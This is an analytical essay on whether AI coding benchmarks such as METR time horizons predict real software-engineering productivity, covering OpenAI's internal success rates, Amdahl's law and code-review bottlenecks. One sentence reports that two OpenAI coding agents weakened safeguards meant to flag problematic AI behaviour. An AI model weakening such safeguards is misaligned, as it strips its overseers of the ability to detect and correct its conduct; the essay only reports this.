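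In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the institute, experts gave a median 20% chance that one measure of AI progress would triple in pace by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure now looks low, because METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. That estimate uses a different measure and covers only one company, so it does not settle the question.

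The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer. The experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario as the best match for 2030. The institute first presented that figure as the probability the experts gave the scenario, but corrected its wording after readers objected.

### Are good benchmark forecasters good at forecasting jobs?

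Nobody appears to have tested whether the people who were most accurate about benchmarks were also most accurate about adoption, productivity or employment. The closest evidence is the AI Digest survey, whose respondents as a group predicted coding benchmarks well but underestimated revenue by almost half. Those results are medians, so they don't show whether the individuals who did best on SWE-bench Verified did better or worse than others on revenue. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, not how much more their engineers produce.

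The experts in METR's productivity trial wrongly expected AI to save developers almost 40% of their time. They weren't asked about benchmarks, so the trial can't show how accuracy on benchmarks relates to accuracy on productivity. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and how large they thought the long-run risks were. This is a reason not to assume that people who are good at one kind of forecast are right about another.

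Some forecasts about jobs have no results yet. The institute's experts expect people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, which is roughly the current share and about half the 15% share in 2019 and 2023. Superforecasters expect 10% by 2040. On Metaculus, 57 people have forecast US developer employment relative to 2025 in *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the wider US economy. The institute's panel has answered questions about both coding tests and hiring, so its forecasts could allow the first proper comparison of the two once its 2026 hiring figures are in.

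## Whether test results carry over to real software work

Nearly every forecast that gives a date for AI automating software engineering starts from tests that a computer can score. People who extrapolate from these tests expect performance on real work to follow the same curve, perhaps after a delay. The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer reported. Critics answer that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with clear answers, so they consider a high score weak evidence that an agent gets work right almost every time or can navigate a particular company's code.

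METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and found that agents did worse on messier ones. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but warned that all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and labs have focused their training. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the gap between tests and real work, and whether it is closing.

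### From 50% to 99% success

People usually quote horizons for 50% success. An engineer who got only half of her assignments right would not keep her job, so anyone forecasting automation needs to consider higher success rates.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for this in 2025. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

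P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This is LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, applied to time instead of steps. The table uses a horizon of 27 hours, the highest that METR reported in November 2026.

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 9 hours |
| 90% | 4 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% shortens the horizon by a factor of 69, or about six doublings. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, a forecaster who requires 99% must wait 22 months longer for the same horizon than one who accepts 50%. That is a long delay for someone predicting 2027, but it doesn't refute extrapolation.

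Measured horizons fall faster than Ord's model predicts. The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
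| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

Opus 4.6 could do some very long tasks but failed at a fair number of short ones, possibly because it had blind spots. If it always failed 17% of tasks, whatever their length, and had a constant chance of failing per hour of task length on the rest, its horizons would be 14.5 hours at 50% success and just over an hour at 80%, matching the measured values. This match doesn't prove the explanation, because two adjustable quantities were used to fit two numbers. But METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest blind spots, since that model failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt.

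If most failures come from blind spots, an engineer who learns to recognise them can safely delegate the remaining work. In the example, Opus 4.6 would complete 80% of six-hour tasks of the kinds it could do. An engineer who can't recognise the blind spots in advance has to check everything. Blind spots also make extrapolation less reliable than random slips do. An agent that always fails the same 17% of tasks can't reach a 99% success rate unless that share shrinks, however long its time horizon gets.

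Some of the drop between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons may be noise. The lower end of METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon was 5.3 hours, only five times the 80% figure. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, and its later estimate of the 50% horizon was about 12 hours. A ratio of 14 is probably too high for current models. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of only two hours, less than the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for the older Claude Mythos Preview.

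METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow about as fast as 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed similar trends.

### Changes that maintainers would reject

Maintainers may reject code that passes every test. In a study from March 2026, summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed changes that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes, for reasons including poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

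At that rate, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change for only about 40% of the problems. The effect on a time horizon could be greater. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes on tasks of every length, an agent could not exceed 50% acceptance even on the shortest tasks, and its 50% horizon would fall to almost zero.

That calculation treats every rejection as final, but maintainers often send back human colleagues' first drafts too. METR warned only that benchmark scores overstate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". An agent that gets a comment such as "use our existing date function" can usually fix the problem in minutes. The study is therefore stronger evidence against task automation, where no human gives feedback, than against the claim that agents save engineers time. It also tested agents from before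 March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

The best evidence from real work comes from OpenAI, which sells coding agents. In November 2026, its *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed work that OpenAI researchers had handed them, without anyone stepping in. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two are rough calculations that fit METR's type of curve to those percentages, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

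| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the horizon at 80% barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length also became flatter, as it would if agents kept failing some tasks of every length. The 80% result is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it.

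OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Success rates would have risen even without better models if researchers had learned which tasks agents were good at, but the rates would understate the improvement if growing confidence had led researchers to hand over harder problems.

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. Serving code is much closer to ordinary software engineering than watching a training run is, so this result counts against the view that coding will be the easiest part of a lab's work to automate.

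An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using. Suppose an engineer gives it a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the work herself if the agent failed. At a 25% success rate she spends 2.75 hours on average, at 46% she spends 2.1, and at 79% she spends 1.1. She saves time in every case if her check catches the failures, but she has to be available to take over.

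OpenAI's staff seem to find their agents valuable but flawed. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But researchers also complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

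### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI published its figures, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared them, along with internal data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with predictions based on benchmarks. He made the predictions by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. He calculated that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based estimate for the matching model was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

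He also made the comparison using the best model available from any company on 1 September. Its estimated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes calculated above, and 9 minutes for Google.

The larger ratios, 133 and 177, overstate the disagreement with METR's results. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, but that figure was for 50% success. The equivalent at 80% is probably 4.5 to 7 hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR's harder new tasks may lower its figures a little, but Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are much better supported than the larger ones.

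Much of the remaining gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base their estimates on different people's working times. METR timed people new to the code, whereas OpenAI's bands appear to refer to its own researchers, who already know its systems. Converted to the time a maintainer would need, METR's 27-hour horizon becomes 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes OpenAI's implied 50% horizon of 2.2 hours.

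At 80% success, the same correction gives about 15 to 80 minutes, and only the low end is close to OpenAI's figure. Knowledge of the code could therefore explain most or all of the gap at 50% success, but probably not all of it at 80%. The correction comes from one small test at METR, so it shows only that the two sets of figures might be compatible.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay automation, by about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, adding a fixed delay won't correct forecasts based on benchmarks.

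### Three replies

Naam lists three objections from readers. One is that some of the tasks inside the companies were impossible, perhaps because an experiment depended on data that didn't exist. METR's tasks are well specified, and people have completed most of them, so this problem affects its time horizons much less.

This reply has some merit, particularly at 80% success. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Excluding the impossible tasks would raise the implied 80% horizon for October from 16 minutes to 34. Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would rise only to about 78 minutes, several times shorter than the estimates from METR's tests. The reply also doesn't obviously explain slow growth, unless researchers began to delegate more impossible tasks over time.

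Another objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Some of its benchmarks have little to do with software, and a conversion that worked for older models can fail for newer ones. The 26.7-hour estimate suggests that this happened. But using METR's direct measurements instead still leaves a 22- to 34-fold gap, so the objection mostly affects Naam's largest numbers.

The remaining possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, and Anthropic measured success differently from OpenAI.

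To account for the whole gap, though, Anthropic would need to be about a year and a half ahead of OpenAI at the current pace. That is hard to reconcile with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The result gives no sign of such a large lead in real work either, although Epoch is a research organisation and its tasks differ from a software company's.

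Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so outsiders can't rule out a larger lead in the company's unreleased models. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and urged Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR (2026) also tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

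Google's internal evidence is consistent with Naam's. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Google added that parts of the work were becoming automated but that people remained involved.

### Knowing a particular codebase

Engineers use "context" to mean everything about a job that the request leaves out. In the online shop that wants to let customers change their delivery address, the team might have an unwritten rule that only one part of the system is allowed to edit addresses. The shop might have removed an earlier version of the feature because thieves used it to redirect parcels bought with stolen cards, and only someone who was there might remember why. Testing the change properly may also require access to the courier's system, which the agent doesn't have.

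An agent that doesn't know the particulars of a project can write good code that doesn't fit it. Karpathy's agents did this when they kept replacing his custom component with the standard one. Benchmarks mostly don't test for this problem. METR, for example, makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents.

AI companies have made it easier for agents to use context that somebody has written down. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job can fill that space with code, error messages and the agent's own notes. With context compaction, the agent replaces older material with a summary so that it can keep working. OpenAI used this to make GPT-5.2-Codex better at long jobs across many files, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Laid Out Its 2026 Roadmap*. Teams can also write instructions, such as "never edit addresses outside the orders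 service", in files that an agent reads before each task.

These tools help least with knowledge that nobody has written down. Summaries can also omit a detail that matters hours later, and old documents often contradict the current code, so the agent has to guess which is right. A new hire usually remembers a correction, but an agent remembers it only if someone, or the agent itself, saves a note and the agent finds it in a later session.

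Memory doesn't solve the problem of access either, because companies decide what an agent may use, and they may have good reasons to keep it away from customers' data or live servers. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reported. Incidents like this make it harder to give agents the permissions that experienced engineers have.

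Companies are partly to blame when agents lack context, and they now have a strong reason to fix this. A firm that has relied on long-serving staff to remember its decisions can start recording them for its agents. If missing context explains most of the gap between test results and real work, the gap could shrink quickly at firms that do this, even without better models. Better records will help much less if the main problem is mistakes that no document would have prevented.

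### A test that could settle it

A software company could answer much of this by drawing tasks at random from its backlog, before anyone has decided whether an agent could do them. Its engineers would estimate how long each task would take them and later exclude any that proved impossible. Agents would get the same documents and permissions as an employee, and maintainers would decide whether to merge the results without knowing who wrote them. The company would also count the faults that appeared over the next six months. Repeating some tasks without the company's accumulated notes would show how much context matters.

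The decisive number would be the growth rate of the 80% horizon when the company repeats the test with each new model. If the horizon starts at the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures and doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's horizons do, it will reach about 2 hours 45 minutes by October 2027 and a full working day in spring 2028. If it instead grows from there as slowly as OpenAI's figures imply for March to October 2026, it will be about 26 minutes in October 2027 and won't reach a working day until around 2034.

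A result near three hours would support forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks, with their dates pushed back a year or two. A result near half an hour would mean progress on METR's tasks had largely stopped predicting progress on dependable engineering work, even if time horizons on those tasks had reached months by then.

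## How much of software engineering is writing code

How much faster coding can speed up an engineer's whole job depends on how much of her time coding takes. The full form of Amdahl's law also covers AI that makes coding faster without making it instantaneous:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of working time that coding took before AI, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes coding. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, is all other work, which the law assumes takes as long as before.

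Suppose coding takes 30% of an engineer's time, or 12 hours of a 40-hour week, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding then takes 1.2 hours and her other work still takes 28, so she finishes a week's work in 29.2 hours, 1.37 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, she would still need the 28 hours, so she could work at most 1.43 times as fast. If coding took 80% of her time, the same AI would make the whole job 3.6 times as fast.

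Most of the benefit comes from the first improvement. A later model that coded ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.37 to 1.42, because coding would already be down to 4% of her working time. A survey of engineers who already rely on agents therefore can't supply *f*, because it would measure the share of time spent coding after the speed-up (4% in this example) instead of the share before it (30%).

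### Where developers' time goes

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024, before coding agents spread. The developers reported how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week. Communication and meetings took about 12% of their time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. They wanted to spend 20% of their time coding.

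Other surveys give higher figures. *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding* (Danshyna, 2025) cites a finding by the market research firm IDC that application development took 16% of developers' time in 2024. Participants in the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of a regular week writing code. Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* cites a 2019 survey that found 32%. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon has said its developers spend about an hour a day coding, which would be about 13% of an eight-hour day.

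| Developers | Basis of the figure | Time spent coding | Speed-up if AI codes ten times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Hours recalled for the past week | 11% | 1.11x | 1.12x |
| Amazon, 2024 | Company statement | about 13% | 1.13x | 1.14x |
| IDC survey, 2024 | Estimated share of a typical month | 16% | 1.17x | 1.19x |
| Field study, published 2026 | Estimated share of a regular week | 29% | 1.35x | 1.41x |
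| Sonar survey, 2019 | Estimated share of the working week | 32% | 1.40x | 1.47x |

Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts as coding. Microsoft's developers reported "coding new features" separately from refactoring (tidying up existing code), debugging and writing tests, while Sonar's category was "writing or improving code". Hashnode Hub's *Developers spend most of their time not coding* explains that IDC's respondents also split their month among operational tasks, such as monitoring how well applications run.

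The Microsoft figure may also be low because only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey and the company was in the middle of a security push. The five largest shares add up to 43%. If they were averages, the other eleven activities would have to average slightly more than the fifth-largest, which is impossible. The published shares are therefore probably medians, and the average for coding could be higher.

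All these figures rely on what developers or their employers say. But *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares surveys with studies that record developers' activity directly, and finds that coding takes less than half of the working week in both.

A broader definition changes the answer more than any of this. In the field study, debugging took another 14% of the week and running tests 10%. Coding agents do both, so a forecaster could reasonably set *f* at 53%. Speeding up all three activities tenfold would make the whole job 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.35 times if only writing code sped up.

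### A company that doubled its pull requests

Records of what developers produce provide a check on this arithmetic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

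Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They accounted for company-wide trends by using other developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a comparison group. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and reached 1.46 times its earlier level as they used it more. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in everyone's output in early 2026, which AI may or may not have caused. He and colleagues therefore put the true effect of AI between about 1.5x and 2.09x,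 though some of their alternative statistical methods gave much smaller estimates. They regard the company as a near-best case.

Amdahl's law can also be used to calculate the minimum share of a job that AI must have sped up to produce a given overall gain. To make the whole job 1.46 times as fast, AI must have sped up at least 32% of it (1 − 1/1.46), and a 2.09x gain requires at least 52%. Both exceed the 11% to 16% of the job that was coding in the 2024 figures. Either AI was helping with more than writing code, or pull requests overstate how much faster the whole job went, and both are plausible. Pull request counts leave out design, meetings and mentoring, so a developer under pressure to merge more could neglect those without lowering the count.

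The gain also depended on the age of the repository (the store of code for a project). In repositories created since 2022, developers opened 44% more pull requests after adopting AI, while in older ones the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. A forecast that applies this company's average to a bank running thirty-year-old software would probably be too optimistic.

### From commits to releases

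In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several points between the first line of code and the finished product, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

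Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect was smaller at later stages of the process. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

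Amdahl's law would give a 1.3x gain in releases if AI had made 23% of the job instantaneous, and that share falls within the range of the time-use surveys. The match is partly luck, since one release can contain far more work than another.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort, and a very high one would mean that code could replace that effort. In their model, if a stage depends equally on code and human effort, doubling the code that reaches it raises its output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

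The model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, so it allows a smaller speedup than Amdahl's law does. But a developer who saves ten hours of coding can spend some of them reviewing colleagues' work, and companies can reassign people to the later stages. Both changes should ease the bottleneck somewhat.

The number of new apps rose after mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, though it changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise on any of the four. A larger share of apps failed to find even a modest audience.

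These results may understate what AI has done for companies, because the data exclude most software that firms write for internal use. Some of the missing releases could also be late, because code can take weeks or months to ship and agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026).

### How review, testing and release become the slow steps

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that people can't read code much faster than they used to, while an agent can produce a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph.

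Delays can grow much faster than the amount of work. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day and eight arrive, at irregular times. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, each takes an average of 1/(10 − 8) days, or half a day, to get through. If arrivals rise to 9.5, the average becomes two days, so 19% more work makes the delay four times as long. At sixteen a day, the backlog grows by six every day. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this because it includes only hours of work, not time spent waiting.

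The best reviewers are often the scarcest. A junior engineer interviewed for Chen and Stratton's study of bottlenecks in software firms had only one senior colleague who could approve changes, and that colleague looked at them about once a week. The anecdote comes from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the study's October version. According to the summary, requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled after firms adopted agents, while pull requests stayed the same size, which suggests that drafts got worse as well as more numerous. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes went through no extra rounds of revision but took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, even after adjusting for size.

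Developers notice the extra checking even when they like the tools. In a survey of 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. In another survey, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, 45% of engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (reported in Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026).

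Testing can become a bottleneck because automated tests catch only the failures somebody thought to test for. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a developer who built an exam-grading application without writing any code by hand. The serious defects passed the automated tests and appeared only in the browser, in the application's exchanges with a language model, or after deployment. However quickly the AI produced a new version, she still had to check whether it did what its users needed.

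Companies such as Meta sometimes release software slowly on purpose, giving a new version to a small group first and watching for faults before extending it to everyone. Faster coding doesn't shorten that wait. Build systems, which assemble and test each change, can also become overloaded. O'Reilly cites data on 28 million automated runs from CircleCI, which runs such systems, in which activity was high on the branches where developers prepare changes but flat or falling on the main version of the code. At Anthropic, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said that verification, code review and security had replaced coding as her team's bottlenecks.

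This extra checking breaks the law's assumption that the rest of the job takes as long as before. If coding takes 30% of the week and becomes ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.37. If review also doubles from 10% to 20% of the original week, the speed-up falls to 1.20. AI also adds new activities. In analysing screen recordings from METR's 2025 productivity trial, Becker and colleagues needed separate labels for waiting for the AI, reading its output and cleaning up its code.

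### When agents take over the other stages

People who expect large speed-ups reply that *f* isn't fixed. Agents already run tests and fix the errors they find, and they increasingly review changes and help to deploy them. In November 2026 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. If AI speeds up several parts of the job, the law still works, but each part needs its own share and its own speed-up:

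speed-up = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …)

The table applies this to the field study's figures for developers' time. The speed-ups are hypothetical.

| What AI speeds up | Whole job |
|---|---|
| Writing code, 10x | 1.35x |
| Writing code, 10x; debugging and running tests, 3x | 1.7x |
| Writing code, debugging and running tests, 10x | 1.9x |
| Everything except meetings, 10x | 3.9x |

Teams can also reorganise so that they have less of the slow work to do. At the company with the doubling target, managers who adopted AI increased their pull requests by 86%, more than any other group, which suggests that some had gone back to coding. One engineer directing several agents may need fewer meetings than five engineers dividing up the same work.

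The best evidence that a later stage has sped up comes from code review at Meta. Developers there were submitting 51% more changes each than a year earlier, and the share reviewed within a day was falling. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without waiting for a person. RADAR first excludes sensitive code, then uses a statistical model to predict how likely a change is to cause a failure. A language model reviews the remaining changes and rejects any it classifies as risky, and automatic checks follow.

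RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged 62% of them. Their median time in review, including waiting, was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. Engineers later reversed them only a third as often, and they caused serious failures at one-fiftieth of the usual rate. But RADAR picks the safest changes, so they should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. For code written by people, the default setting admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk. The results show that Meta can automate the easy part of review, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest, but not that AI can do the hard part.

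At the company that He and colleagues followed, the share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Delays across the company shrank again in 2026, but mainly because more changes bypassed careful human review. Among the changes that still got careful human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merging, compared with about 63 before the surge.

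This counts as a faster review stage only if the skipped reviews didn't matter. The share of changes that the company reversed didn't rise, which suggests that many of the skipped reviews hadn't mattered. But the study couldn't measure outages or how hard the code would be to maintain. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% said their code had become more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

Elsewhere, adding an AI reviewer hasn't clearly solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. People with the longest queues may be the most likely to try it, which would hide some of its benefit. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), by another Meta team,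 found that existing AI reviewers commented too much on style and too little on correctness, security and performance. The team's newer tool points authors to the riskiest parts of their own changes so they can do the review themselves. Meta had not traced any defects to these self-reviewed changes when the team reported its results.

The reply is right that *f* can grow to include debugging, testing and routine review. The evidence that difficult review has become faster is much weaker, and some of the apparent speedup comes from doing less of that review.

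### Using the law in a forecast

Amdahl's law can rule out a forecast that faster coding alone will make engineers ten times as productive. That would require coding to take at least 90% of their time, and the highest share in any survey above is 32%. Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder assumes that AI will eventually speed up a lab's engineers by 20x. If that speedup applies to their whole job, the law implies that no more than 5% of their former work can still take as long as it used to. Meetings alone took 12% of the week at Microsoft and 17% in the field study.

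But that doesn't make 20x impossible. The law doesn't require meetings, or any other part of the job, to stay at their old speed, and an AI that did everything would have no human bottleneck. A sceptic who sets *s* at 1 for everything except coding is forecasting what AI won't learn to do, and needs evidence for that just as an optimist does. The law also can't be used to predict a date, because it doesn't include how fast AI is improving.

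It also assumes that people do the same mix of work as before. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. If an engineer still spends 30% of her week coding but does it ten times as fast, she completes what would have taken 3.7 weeks by hand (0.7 + 0.3 × 10), compared with a speed-up of only 1.37x when the mix of work stayed the same.

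Engineers seem to be changing what they work on. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 30% of 74 respondents said the main value of coding agents was help with unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies, and about as many named speed on their usual tasks. This may partly explain why Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code without becoming eight times as productive. The 3.7 weeks of work contain ten times as much code as before but no more of anything else, so their value depends on whether anyone has chosen the right things to build.

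## Whether requirements and product judgment will stay with people

Many people who accept that AI will write nearly all code still expect engineers to keep deciding what the software should do and answering for it when it goes wrong. Their argument draws on two essays from the 1980s.

### Brooks and Naur

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out the concepts that make up a program, including what it should do in every case. The accidental difficulty is expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a real machine. Brooks thought the hardest single part of the work was "deciding precisely what to build". He doubted that removing accidental difficulty could make programmers ten times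 as productive, because it would have to account for at least nine-tenths of their work.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory. People who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to change it. Naur thought that documents could not fully convey a theory, and that a program therefore dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. In his example, a second team took over a compiler with full documentation and advice from the team that wrote it, yet proposed extensions that would have ruined its design.

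Both essays leave more room for automation than people who cite them often suggest. Brooks counted design as essential work, and agents now do a good deal of it. He also recommended attacking essential difficulty with quick prototypes, because he thought clients rarely know what they want until they try something, and agents make prototypes very easy to build. Naur's three abilities can be used to test an agent as well as a person. An agent that has just read the online shop's code can often explain and change it, but will struggle to justify a rule whose reason nobody wrote down.

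### Decide, execute, deliver

The fullest recent version of the argument comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. It has five steps:

1. Software work has three layers. "Decide" covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. "Execute" covers design and implementation. "Deliver" covers testing, integration and maintenance. Engineers move back and forth among them and need a deep understanding of the code and the business throughout.
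2. AI has already compressed most of the execute layer, so making execution instant and perfect would change little.
3. Deciding resists automation because it depends on users' needs, the market, the company's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once AI can make a certain decision, making it well no longer gives a company an edge, and people move on to higher-level decisions.
4. Delivering resists automation because a team has to answer for what it ships. Today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical code they don't understand. If it becomes reliable, society can still choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy.
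5. Better models alone will therefore not replace engineers. An engineer will come to resemble a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

There is good evidence that execution has shrunk much more than the rest of the job. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose by only 30% while the amount of code multiplied, which fits this well. The further claim that writing code was never the bottleneck is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study, and at 61% it would have been most of the job.

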